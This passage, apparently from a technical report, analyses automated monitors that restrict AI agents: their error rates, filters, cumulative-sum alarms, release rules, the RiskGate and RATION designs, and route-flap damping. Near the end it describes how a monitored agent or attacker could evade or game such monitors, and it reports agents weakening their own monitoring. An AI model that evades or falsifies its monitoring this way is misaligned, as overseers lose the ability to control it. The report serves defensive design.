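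The right response to an alarm depends on how disruptive that response is. In this example, a restriction is worthwhile only if acting on one harmful session justifies restricting 101 harmless ones. A one-minute hold on a payment could easily meet that condition, but a week without access to the model probably wouldn't. A loop can apply the milder response at a low threshold and the more severe one only after the signal crosses a higher threshold or a second check confirms the risk.

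### Error rates of deployed monitors

Anthropic and OpenAI have published measurements for monitors that can restrict live AI systems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to stop people from tricking its models into helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Monitor | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
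| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor, February 2026 | Difficult user prompts labelled by experts | Caught 77.8% of risky prompts; 37.1% of flags were correct |
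| OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor, February 2026 | Difficult model responses labelled by experts | Caught 88.8% of risky responses; 24.1% of flags were correct |
| Anthropic's weapons classifier | A month of real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flagged 0.05% of all queries |

These figures measure different things. The 0.05 percent figure includes correct flags, so it is an upper limit on the share of queries that were false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues measured it in shadow deployment, in which the classifier records verdicts on real traffic without acting on them. Designers of a closed loop can use the same method to measure false alarms before the loop starts to affect its own readings.

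OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, including attacks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor. The share of flags that are correct could be higher or lower on ordinary traffic, where harmless requests are easier to classify but harmful ones are presumably rarer. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepted more false alarms to miss fewer harmful requests. According to its *path to astra*, OpenAI has since strengthened the system by adding classifiers for GPT-5.6 that read the model's internal activations, and later by improving how its safeguards handle context from several conversations.

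The 17 percent miss rate for auto mode comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The choice of test cases matters even more. An outside test, summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, used 128 scenarios that varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. In that test, auto mode missed 81 percent of the dangerous actions and blocked 19.8 percent of the harmless ones. Of the 253 actions, 93 never reached the classifier because auto mode lets some kinds of action through unchecked. Among the other 160, the classifier still missed 70 percent of the dangerous ones.

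Human approval is also a noisy risk signal. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, whereas auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

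Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when a monitor checks every action. At 40 tool calls a minute and a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a harmless agent would be wrongly blocked almost ten times an hour. It would reach auto mode's limit of 20 blocks in about two hours, if the classifier checked every call and its errors were independent. A limit on the share of calls blocked, rather than the number, would not penalise long sessions. According to Anthropic, the agent usually has to retry only once after a false block.

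Auto mode also shows that a second check can reduce false blocks but increase misses. Its fast first stage blocks 8.5 percent of harmless calls and misses 6.6 percent of the unauthorised actions. A slower second stage then rechecks only what the first stage flagged. This cuts false blocks to 0.4 percent but raises misses to 17 percent, because the second stage wrongly clears some unauthorised actions and can't catch those the first stage missed.

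Designers should measure detection and false alarm rates for their own system. Dubey first assumed that a language model acting as a judge would catch 90 percent of failures with 2 percent false alarms. When tested, the judge caught 55 percent with 5 percent false alarms. Under the assumed rates, a design that consults the judge only when a cheaper monitor is uncertain had appeared to retain 82 percent of the detections from judging every step. That figure fell to 43 percent with the measured rates.

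### Filtering and the delay it adds

Averaging n independent readings divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n and delays the signal by (n − 1)/2 readings. Averaging nine readings therefore cuts the noise to a third and delays the signal by four readings.

Exponential smoothing needs to store only one number:

new average = old average + a × (reading − old average).

Exponential smoothing with weight a on the newest reading reduces the noise to √(a/(2 − a)) times the original, with an average lag of (1 − a)/a readings. With a = 0.2, the noise falls to a third and the lag is four readings, the same as for a nine-reading moving average. After a sudden jump, exponential smoothing registers 20 percent of the change at the first reading and 87 percent after nine, while the moving average registers 11 percent at first and all of it after nine. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifier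 with a moving average over 16 tokens (the word fragments a language model produces), so that one spurious spike wouldn't get a whole answer flagged. In use, they replaced it with exponential smoothing because it requires less memory.

Both formulas assume independent errors. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that readings from language models tend to depend on earlier ones. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, and the correlation halves with every further step, averaging nine readings leaves 53 percent of the noise instead of 33 percent, with the same lag.

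A filter inside a feedback loop also affects how strongly the controller can respond without overshooting. Suppose the coding agent's score jumps from a steady 20 to 80 when its work becomes entirely risky. With K = 0.5 and no filter, the action limit falls to 17.5 within two minutes and settles at 10 without overshoot. With exponential smoothing at a = 0.2, the limit is still 32 after two minutes, then falls almost to zero in minute nine because the smoothed score stays high after the true score has dropped. Avoiding this overshoot requires reducing K to 0.056, and the loop then takes about 35 minutes to remove 90 percent of the excess.

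This loop works better without the filter and with K set to 0.2. An integral controller already averages its readings, because each one moves the limit only part of the way. At this setting it passes on a third of the noise, as the filter would, but removes 90 percent of the excess in 11 minutes. Filters are more useful for on/off decisions, where one bad reading can otherwise trigger the full restriction.

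### The cumulative-sum test

An average gives old and new readings a fixed weight whether or not anything has changed. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, instead adds up evidence of a change and discards it when readings return to normal. After each reading, the monitor calculates

new total = max(0, old total + reading − normal level − allowance)

and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The allowance is usually half the smallest shift worth detecting.

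Suppose the coding agent's score is normally 10 with a standard deviation of 4, and a rise to 14 is worth detecting. The allowance is then 2, so each reading adds its excess over 12. The scores 14, 18, 12, 20, 16 and 22 produce totals of 2, 8, 8, 16, 20 and 30. The alarm sounds at the sixth reading, when the total first exceeds the threshold of 20.

The table compares this test with a threshold of about 22 applied to each reading separately. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, both give a false alarm about once every 930 readings.

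| Average score during the violation | Readings until alarm, single threshold | Readings until alarm, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 52 | 10 |
| 18 | 7 | 4 |
| 22 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum detects small, persistent shifts much faster than a single threshold does, but large shifts slightly more slowly. A designer can run both and reserve the single threshold for extreme readings, though the monitor will then produce false alarms from both. Exponential smoothing with a well-chosen threshold detects small shifts about as fast as the cumulative sum. Neither method suits risk that rises so slowly that it stays within the allowance for a long time.

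Experiments on language models show a similar pattern. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tested ways to detect when a model starts to make things up. At the same false-alarm rate, a cumulative-sum test with a learned score took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the onsets it caught, compared with 31 for a detector that judged each token separately. Dubey compared a monitor that accumulates evidence with one that has no memory on 1,002 agent runs with deliberately introduced failures. The accumulating monitor detected 40 percentage points more failures when the run continued for at least nine steps after the failure began, but only 9 points more when three or fewer steps remained. In a separate collection of failed runs, 61 percent ended within three steps of the failure's onset, leaving little time to accumulate evidence.

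The log(1/α) threshold in the detection-delay formula guarantees only a minimum average interval between false alarms, as *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also notes. The coding agent's threshold of 20 is equivalent to 5 on that scale, which guarantees an average of at least 148 readings between false alarms. The actual average in this example is about 930. Real noise may be correlated or produce extreme values more often, so Dubey instead records the highest total in each of a set of healthy runs and chooses a threshold that only a small share of those totals exceed.

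Another option is a threshold that adjusts itself to maintain a chosen alarm rate, as *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes for groups of AI agents. The printed update rule has the wrong sign, so it raises the threshold after every quiet reading. A working version would raise it after an alarm and lower it slightly after a quiet reading. Even the corrected rule is risky in a live loop, because if violations become more common, it will raise the threshold until alarms are as rare as before. The rule should therefore use only data that the designer knows to be harmless.

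### Sizing the hysteresis band and the hold time

Noise causes the most switching when the true score lies midway between the level that triggers the restriction and the level that lifts it. If the hysteresis band between them is h points wide, the average number of readings between switches is then

1/Φ(−h/(2σ)),

where Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Width of band | Average readings between switches caused by noise |
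|---|---|
| No band | 2 |
| 2σ | 6 |
| 4σ | 44 |
| 6σ | 741 |

With one reading a minute, a band of 6σ reduces these switches to about one every 12 hours. For the coding agent, σ is 4, so the band would be 24 points wide. If a score of 20 triggered the restriction, only a score of −4, which is impossible, would lift it. Averaging nine readings reduces σ to 1.3 and the band to 8 points, but adds a four-minute lag. A score of 12 would then lift the restriction. That is just above the agent's normal score of 10, so the restriction can end when the agent returns to normal work.

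A designer can measure σ by keeping the action limit fixed while the agent does harmless work and recording how much the agent's risk score varies. If the loop runs during the measurement, the controller's adjustments will inflate the result. Scoring the same log several times shows how much of the variation comes from the monitor, which matters if the monitor is a language model that can give different scores to identical input.

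A minimum hold time keeps the restriction in place long enough for the readings to reflect it. With a nine-minute average and a one-minute reaction delay, the hold should last at least ten minutes, because until then the average still includes readings from before the restriction. The hold should apply only to lifting a restriction, since waiting before imposing one would add to the reaction delay. With a ten-minute hold, each false alarm restricts a harmless agent for at least ten minutes, or about 1 percent of its working time if there is one false alarm every 930 minutes.

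### Why more monitors may not help

Averaging several monitors reduces noise without the lag of averaging over time, but only to the extent that their errors differ. Averaging five monitors whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 leaves 44 percent of a single monitor's variance, according to Nagaraj and Lee's formula for monitors that share errors. At that correlation, adding more monitors cannot reduce the variance below 30 percent.

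In the example of a million sessions, a second check also removes fewer false alarms when the monitors' errors are correlated. Suppose a second monitor with the same error rates had to confirm each alarm. If its errors were independent of the first monitor's, 100 of the 9,999 false alarms would remain. If the two monitors' false alarms had a correlation of 0.3, about 3,070 would remain.

The errors of language model judges are often correlated at around this level. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which gave the panel the statistical weight of 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Using different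 model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

A majority vote can even do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that 15 models voting together answered 84.3 percent of questions about Colombian law correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Using better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve. These studies tested models on questions and judging tasks, so the correlation between monitors of a live agent could be higher or lower.

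The practical remedy is to combine monitors that use different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues combined a classifier that reads the conversation's text with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The probe's scores correlated less with the text classifier's than a second text classifier's scores did, even though all three were trained on the same examples. The probe and the text classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two text classifiers did together.

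Dubey found a similar benefit from combining different methods. The language model judge caught every case in which an agent drifted from its goal but only 18 percent of cases with corrupted input data, while the statistical monitor caught all of those with corrupted data. A third method used ordinary code to recalculate the agent's stated totals from its tool results and confirm that it had made every required call. These checks caught 96 percent of failures with no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54 percent and raised 11 false alarms. The code checks work only for tasks with results that code can verify, but for those tasks they are a much better basis for automatic restriction than another language model's opinion.

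Before adding a monitor, a designer can run it alongside the existing ones on the same harmless sessions and count the false alarms they share. If two monitors each have a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and their errors are independent, both should raise a false alarm on about one session in 10,000. If both do so on one in 300, the correlation between their false alarms is above 0.3. Running all the monitors on known violations shows whether the new one catches any that the others miss.

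## Deciding when to restore capability

After a loop restricts an AI system, a minimum hold time prevents release before the readings reflect the restriction, but the designer must also choose how the restriction ends. Under a tighten-only rule, the automatic controller may restrict but never relax, so a person must restore capability. Timed release lifts the restriction after a set period. Gradual release raises the limit in steps while the system behaves well. With human release, a person decides on each restriction separately. A designer can reserve human release for the most severe restrictions and let automatic rules lift the rest.

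| Release rule | Can it oscillate? | Can it lock up? | How could someone exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten-only | No | Yes, after enough false alarms | By setting off alarms to disable a harmless system |
| Timed release | Yes, if the cause is still there when the time is up | Only if new alarms keep restarting the timer | By waiting |
| Gradual release on good behaviour | Yes, if the restriction itself improves the readings | Yes, if the restricted system can't do anything that counts as good behaviour | By behaving well until the limit is back up |
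| Human release | Only as fast as people approve releases | Yes, if nobody responds | By deceiving the reviewer or stealing their login |

### Waiting times and evidence

False alarms accumulate under a rule that can only tighten limits. The coding agent's cumulative-sum monitor, which takes a reading every minute, raises a false alarm about every 930 minutes. If each one permanently cut the agent's limit by 10 actions a minute, a harmless agent's limit would fall from 40 actions a minute to zero in about two and a half days.

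Human release avoids this if someone responds. When false alarms come every F minutes and a person takes W minutes to lift each restriction, a harmless agent spends this share of its time under restriction:

W / (F + W).

With F at 930, the share is 6 percent for a one-hour wait and 44 percent for a twelve-hour wait. A company running 1,000 such agents would have to review about 1,500 releases a day, which would take 125 hours at five minutes each. Reviewers with that workload would probably start approving releases without looking closely, as users did with Claude Code's permission prompts.

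Timed release needs no staff, but it restores capability even if the cause of the alarm remains. Suppose an agent does only risky work, the alarm is raised after one minute, and the restriction then stops the agent for ten minutes. The agent works at full speed for one minute in every eleven. At about 40 actions a minute, it takes about 5,200 risky actions a day.

A designer can calculate how much evidence gradual release requires. If a share q of the agent's actions is risky, the chance of n clean actions in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Ruling out a share of q or more with 95 percent confidence therefore takes about 3/q clean actions. If q is one in a thousand, that is 3,000 actions, which take 75 minutes at the full speed of 40 actions a minute and five hours at 10 a minute. Evidence for lifting a limit thus accumulates more slowly when the limit is stricter, and an agent whose limit is zero produces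 none, so it stays locked. Leaving the agent some harmless work to do prevents this.

The calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way before and after release. An agent that behaved well only to regain access would pass any such test, which is a strong reason to have a person restore the most dangerous permissions.

### RiskGate's tighten-only controller

*Governing What You Cannot Observe*, which Marín and Chaudhary published in April 2026, describes a detailed design for a tighten-only loop. Their software, RiskGate, checks each action that an AI agent proposes and tracks three measurements. For each one it calculates the remaining margin:

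margin = (limit − reading) / limit.

The margin is 1 when the reading is zero, 0 when the reading reaches the limit, and negative beyond that.

| Measurement | Limit in the paper's examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Drift: how far the agent's recent tool calls and their outcomes differ from its usual pattern | 0.085 bits for tool calls | 0.5 |
| Bias: the gap between how often RiskGate blocks requests from one group of customers and from everyone else | 25 percentage points | 0.3 |
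| Stability: how erratic the component that learns RiskGate's own drift limits has become | About 3 standard deviations | 0.2 |

The viability index is the weighted average of the three margins, with each margin kept between −1 and 1. RiskGate fits a straight line through the last 50 values of the index and extends it to zero:

estimated time to breach = −(current index) / (slope of the line).

For example, an index of 0.6 that falls by 0.017 a second gives an estimate of 35 seconds.

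The controller, called the Autopilot, tightens the limits if the index drops below 0.3, if the estimated time to breach falls below a chosen minimum, or if any measurement passes its limit. It can't loosen the limits. When it can't tighten them any further and the system is at the edge of a limit, it stops the agent and hands control to a person.

Marín and Chaudhary prove that the Autopilot always has a permitted action available, but they describe the theorem as deliberately weak because stopping the agent is always permitted. The Autopilot can keep the agent within its limits without stopping it only if it tightens faster than the agent drifts, which they assume but don't prove.

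Marín and Chaudhary argue that automatic relaxation invites manipulation. If the agent's drift is 0.08 and the limit is 0.085, the margin is 0.06 as a fraction of the limit. An attacker who got the system to raise the limit to 0.16 would increase the margin to 0.5 without any change in the agent's behaviour. They add that people can reverse an unnecessary restriction but often can't reverse a fraudulent payment or a data leak.

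This is a good argument against letting a controller relax a limit in response to readings that an attacker can influence, but it covers only that kind of attack. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who understands the drift measurement could keep the agent just below the limit, in which case the Autopilot would not tighten anything.

RiskGate is also less strict than its tighten-only rule suggests. The component that learns drift limits chooses from seven or eight candidate limits based on how earlier choices turned out, and it may choose a looser limit. Marín and Chaudhary accept this because the learning is slow and based on evidence. But that evidence consists of later verdicts on whether each decision was right, so an attacker who could influence those verdicts could still loosen the limit.

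The design has no quantitative evaluation. The paper reports no measured detection rates, false alarm rates or delays, and its two worked examples apply the equations to assumed numbers.

### RiskGate's time estimate and rewards

Marín and Chaudhary's estimated time to breach errs toward being too long, although they call it conservative, which a designer would take to mean no longer than the true time. The index is an average, so one measurement can pass its limit while healthy margins elsewhere keep the index well above zero.

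The paper's own example shows how large the error can be. An agent that screens loan applications gradually blocks more applicants from a minority group. At application 300, the bias margin is down to 0.376, but the drift and stability margins are still 0.96 and 0.83. The index is 0.76 and falls by 0.000624 per application, so the estimate is 1,219 more applications, but the bias limit is only about 181 applications away.

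Bias alone could never bring this index to zero. Even if the bias margin fell to −1 while the other two margins stayed where they were, the index would be 0.35, still above the Autopilot's trigger of 0.3. The remaining trigger would respond only after the bias had passed its limit. The Autopilot acts in time in the example because the operator has also set a separate target for bias.

The remedy, which Marín and Chaudhary suggest as an extension, is to fit a line to each margin separately and use the shortest estimate of the remaining time. For bias, the estimate is 0.376 / 0.00208, or 181 applications. This method would still overestimate the time if a margin's decline were speeding up.

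The rewards for the component that learns drift limits also conflict with the stated policy. According to the paper, RiskGate's policy is to accept false alarms rather than miss violations, and missed fraud costs far more than a blocked legitimate transaction. Yet a false alarm scores −2 and a miss only −1. A correct block scores 1.5, and a correctly allowed action scores 0.5.

If an action has a probability p of being harmful, the average reward is 3.5p − 2 for blocking it and 0.5 − 1.5p for allowing it, so blocking is better only when p is above 50 percent. The rewards for correct decisions offset the difference between the penalties, so the learner gives the two errors equal weight. If a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, RiskGate should block any action with more than a 9 percent chance of being harmful. The learner will tend to choose looser limits than that, and it is the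 part of RiskGate that can loosen a limit without a person's involvement.

The loan example has a related problem. As the bias grows, the Autopilot increases the penalty for false alarms relative to misses, which Marín and Chaudhary describe as tightening. By itself, this change would encourage the learner to block less. A tighten-only rule is clear when the limit is an action rate, but when two limits conflict, tightening one can loosen the other.

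### How a restriction can justify itself

Marín and Chaudhary also describe a loop whose restrictions lead to further restrictions. A system with little data about a group of customers starts with strict limits for them. Those limits cause more blocks, which the system records as anomalies and then treats as a reason to keep the limits strict.

A simple model shows when this gets out of hand. Suppose 2 percent of a harmless agent's actions look anomalous, and each recorded anomaly leads, through stricter limits, to r further blocks that also count as anomalies. The recorded share then settles at

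2% / (1 − r).

It doubles to 4 percent when r is 0.5 and reaches 20 percent when r is 0.9. When r is 1 or more, it grows until the system blocks everything. Under a tighten-only rule, the agent stays blocked even if someone later corrects the record.

RiskGate's index can start such a spiral because each margin depends on the limit as well as the reading. Suppose an agent's drift stays at 0.04, with a limit of 0.085. With a bias margin of 0.92 and a stability margin of 0.83, the index stays at 0.71. If the Autopilot then tightens the drift limit to 0.06, the index drops to 0.61. After 25 more readings, the fitted line slopes downwards and predicts a breach in about 207 readings. If the operator's chosen minimum is longer than that, the Autopilot tightens the limit again. Once the limit falls below 0.04, RiskGate blocks the agent, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

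Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge the effect and accept it because it errs on the side of caution. It reduces the chance that the agent causes harm, but it makes a lock-up more likely and misleads the person who decides on the release. Calculating the index against the original limits would avoid both problems.

Another remedy is to leave the loop's own interventions out of the evidence. *RATION* does this for tool calls by not counting those it blocks or holds towards the agent's totals. But the text the agent generates while it reconsiders does count towards a limit on text, so one intervention can make the next one happen sooner.

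### RATION's rising thresholds

Unlike the Autopilot, *RATION* relaxes a limit whenever the agent runs into it. Its main purpose is to protect the agent from instructions that attackers hide in web pages, files and other material it reads. Before each task, a language model extracts the limits the user stated, such as who may receive an email, and matches the task to a category of similar tasks.

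Past harmless runs in that category determine which tools the agent may use. They also set three behavioural thresholds, for all tool calls, for calls that change data or contact outsiders, and for the amount of text processed. Each threshold is normally the 95th percentile of those runs. After each intervention, the behavioural thresholds rise by a factor of 1.5, but the user's limits and the list of tools never relax. The agent may then propose the held call again if it considers the call necessary.

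Suppose the threshold for calls that change data is 20 and the agent repeats every call that the monitor holds. The monitor then intervenes at calls 21, 31, 46, 68 and 102, raising the threshold to 152. Interventions become rarer as the agent does more, so each tenfold increase in activity brings only about six more.

The rule therefore can't lock up an agent that repeats its calls, but it also doesn't limit what the agent does. The next task starts with a new policy, so the higher thresholds don't carry over.

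An attacker could exploit the rule by telling the agent to persist, and *RATION* tests this. The hidden instructions claimed to come from the user and told the agent to repeat the identical call if a checkpoint questioned it. The attack succeeded in 0.6 percent of attempts with the defence and 9.0 percent without it. This is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because the attack usually failed even without the defence.

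The main results come from four benchmarks of simulated tasks and attacks. Each entry gives the figure without the defence, then with it.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
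| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

Most of this protection comes from the fixed rules. On AgentDyn, the user's limits and the list of tools reduced successful attacks from 53.7 to 5.9 percent. Adding the behavioural thresholds reduced them to 1.4 percent, but task completion under attack fell from 63.6 to 57.3 percent. On DTap's telecom tasks, the fixed rules reduced successful attacks from 42.3 to 6.4 percent, and the thresholds made no further difference.

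*RATION* also tested its defence without an attacker, on 12 tasks where the web page the agent needed was missing. The agent did something unsafe in 83.3 percent of runs without a defence, typically by probing parts of the website that the user hadn't mentioned, and in none with the defence. *RATION* attributes this to limits on accumulated activity, but on these tasks it doesn't test those limits separately from the fixed rules.

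The experiments varied the percentile used to set the thresholds but not the factor of 1.5, and they didn't test fixed thresholds. They support adding a pause for reconsideration to a set of firm limits, but they don't show that a rising threshold could contain a persistent agent by itself. A designer who wants the pause could allow two increases, which raise the threshold to 2.25 times its starting value, and then require a person's approval. *RATION* recommends asking the user about violations when the user is available.

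### Penalty and decay in internet routing

A release rule can also depend on the system's history, with a short restriction after a first alarm and a long one after repeated alarms. Internet routers have worked this way since the 1990s. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. A faulty connection can make a route appear and disappear repeatedly, which engineers call flapping. Every change makes routers elsewhere recalculate their own routes.

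Villamizar (1998), in *BGP Route Flap Damping*, compared two ways to limit these changes. A fixed timer is simple but also delays changes to routes with no history of trouble. The alternative, route flap damping, keeps a penalty score for each route. By default, each withdrawal of a route adds 1,000 points, a change in its details adds 500, and the score halves every 15 minutes. Cisco's routers stop using the route when its score exceeds 2,000, Juniper's when it exceeds 3,000, and both use it again once the score falls to 750. The time until release is

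15 minutes × log₂(score / 750).

A score of 3,000 has to halve twice before the route returns, which takes 30 minutes. Each new flap raises the score and extends the wait.

This rule can also keep a restriction in place indefinitely. On a Cisco router, a route that is withdrawn every 17 minutes never scores high enough to trigger damping. But if a burst of flaps has already triggered it, withdrawals at that same pace keep the score above 750, and the router never restores the route.

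### How damping suppressed sound routes

*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) showed that damping could suppress a route for up to an hour after a single withdrawal and return. When a route disappears, other routers try alternative paths one after another and announce each change to their neighbours, which count these announcements as further flaps.

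In an example with five interconnected networks, one withdrawal led a neighbour to receive three changed routes and then a withdrawal. The neighbour's score for the route rose to almost 2,500, above Cisco's threshold, and would have taken about 26 minutes to fall to 750. The network's reaction to the first withdrawal caused the restriction, much as blocked actions can count as anomalies against an AI agent. Mao and colleagues proposed ignoring the pattern of changes that such a search produces, which eliminated the false suppression in every network layout they studied.

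Releasing a route can also cause problems. *Timer interaction in route flap damping* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2005) found in simulations that false suppression explained only 30 percent of the delay after a single flap. Routers suppress and release the same route at different times, and each change triggers updates that can affect the scores at other routers. An AI agent could have a similar problem if it rushed through a backlog after regaining capability and the monitor mistook the burst of activity for a new violation.

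RIPE, a forum for network operators, treated damping as best practice in 2001 but recommended turning it off in 2006 because it did more harm than good. Later measurements revived it. Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, report that 3 percent of address blocks caused 36 percent of the BGP messages at one router during a week. They compare what different thresholds would have done:

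| Threshold | Address blocks suppressed | Reduction in update messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.16% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 1.32% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.22% | 11% |

Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 12,000 lost about three quarters of the reduction in messages, but 98 percent of the suppressed address blocks were no longer suppressed. Pelsser and colleagues recommend a threshold of at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators, and leave the half-life and release level unchanged. They also suggest a test mode that calculates the scores without suppressing anything, so that operators can see what their settings would do before applying them.

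However, they advised manufacturers not to change the defaults, because that could disrupt existing networks. *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping* (Gray, Mosig and colleagues, 2020) found that at least 9 percent of the networks it measured still used damping, most with the outdated default settings. If an AI product has a built-in release rule, many customers will probably also keep its original settings for years.

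### A penalty score for the coding agent

The old settings would work badly for an AI agent. At auto mode's false-alarm rate, a harmless coding agent working at full speed gets a false block about every 6 minutes. Suppose each block adds 1,000 points, Cisco's default thresholds apply, and the restriction slows the agent to 10 calls a minute. If the false blocks come at regular intervals, the agent alternates between about 6 minutes at full speed and about 24 at the slower pace, so it spends almost 80 percent of its time under restriction. The cycle repeats because false blocks are rarer at the slower pace, which lets the score fall far enough for the restriction to be lifted, and they become more frequent again once the agent returns to full speed.

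With a threshold of 6,000, the same agent's score would peak at about 4,000, so the restriction would not start. Random clusters of false blocks would still occasionally push the score past 6,000, but hardly ever past 12,000.

The higher threshold makes the response slower. An agent that triggered a block every three minutes would take half an hour to exceed a score of 6,000 and would never reach 12,000. A penalty score is therefore better suited to persistent, low-level trouble than to emergencies.

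## Protecting the loop from manipulated inputs

So far, this report has treated errors in the risk signal as accidents, so a designer could choose thresholds and hold times from how often they occur. Someone who can influence the readings can choose the size and timing of each error. With a ten-minute hold, accidental alarms restrict a harmless coding agent about 1 percent of the time. A person who can trigger a new alarm within a minute of each release can keep the same agent restricted for ten minutes in every eleven, or 91 percent of the time.

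Manipulation can keep the risk signal low, push it high, or disturb it at moments when the controller's own response causes the damage. The table shows who might want each result.

| Aim | A user | A third party whose content the agent reads | The monitored system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the signal low | Gets help that the limits are meant to prevent | Keeps an agent that follows its hidden instructions at full speed | Finishes a task that the limits obstruct |
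| Push the signal high | Reaches the fallback model, if that model refuses less | Slows down a competitor's or defender's agent | Causes so many false alarms that operators loosen the monitor |
| Time disturbances | Disrupts other users who share the limit | Damages a service with very little effort | Does its risky work just after each release |

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened their own monitoring, so the last column isn't purely hypothetical. The measurements below come from power grids, networks and cloud services, where researchers have studied manipulated feedback for about two decades.

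### False readings that agree with one another

False-data injection replaces true measurements with false ones before they reach the controller. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the standard checks for faulty meters don't prevent it. A control centre estimates the condition of a grid from many meter readings. In a simplified linear model,

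z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of readings, x is the condition of the grid, H describes how the grid's layout relates the two, and e is random error. The centre finds the condition x̂ that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if the mismatch, z − Hx̂, is too large. A single faulty meter usually disagrees with the others and causes a large mismatch. But if an attacker adds Hc to the readings, the estimate shifts by c and the mismatch becomes

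(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the same as before.

The coding agent's monitor could have the same weakness. Suppose it receives counts of 10 deletions, 30 settings changes and 40 total risky actions for the past minute. If someone lowers the settings count to 5, the counts no longer add up and a consistency check raises an alarm. If that person also lowers the total to 15, the check passes and the score falls from 80 to 30. The check is useful only if at least one count comes from a recorder that the person can't alter.

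In simulations of a power grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker who falsified ten could usually set one estimate to a wrong value of their choice. The attack is hard in practice because, as Liu, Ning and Reiter note, the attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes often, and must tamper with well-protected meters or their data. An experienced operator might also notice something odd. A closed-loop risk monitor lacks that last safeguard because it changes the AI's capability limit before anyone looks. An agent may also learn how its monitor works more easily if it can read the monitor's configuration, so the designer should store the configuration where the agent can't read it.

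### How much a hidden attack can achieve

In their 2025 review, *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, Anand, Nguyen and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it never pushes the detector past its alarm threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets an attacker do more without setting off the alarm.

Suppose the coding agent's software compares its score with a second score from an independent log. The two normally differ by random noise with a standard deviation of 4 points. An attacker who sees both scores can understate the first by as much as the threshold on their difference allows. The integral rule then holds the false score at 20 while the true score stays higher.

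| Alarm if the scores differ by more than | Average readings between false alarms | Risky actions a minute during a hidden attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 22 | 14 |
| 12 points | 370 | 16 |
| 16 points | about 15,800 | 18 |

Without an attack, the rule would hold the agent to 10 risky actions a minute. The check limits the effect of the manipulation but doesn't prevent it. Without the check, the attacker could report a score of zero and keep the agent at full speed.

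The designer can compensate by lowering the set point by the amount the check might miss. With a 12-point threshold, a set point of 8 would hold the true score at 20 even during a hidden attack. But the agent's normal score is 10, so the loop would slow the agent's harmless work by about a fifth.

Control theorists can make this allowance more precise when they have a model of the system. In *Security Metrics for Uncertain Interconnected Systems under Stealthy Data Injection Attacks*, Nguyen, Anand and Teixeira (2025) calculate an upper bound on the damage an undetected attacker can do, even if engineers know only how strongly one part of the system can respond. They demonstrate the method in simulations of the power grid across Sweden and northern Denmark. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) combines a detector that limits what an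 attacker can inject unnoticed with a controller that can withstand what the detector misses. Designers of AI monitors rarely have such a model, so a lower set point is a crude but practical substitute for these methods.

These methods usually assume that the attacker can't also change the controller's commands. Anand and colleagues explain that an attacker who controls both the readings and the commands, and knows the system perfectly, can make an attack provably undetectable. The equivalent here would be an agent that can edit its own log and lift its own restriction. The program that enforces the limit should therefore run outside the agent's environment, with credentials that the agent can't use.

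### Alarms that someone causes on purpose

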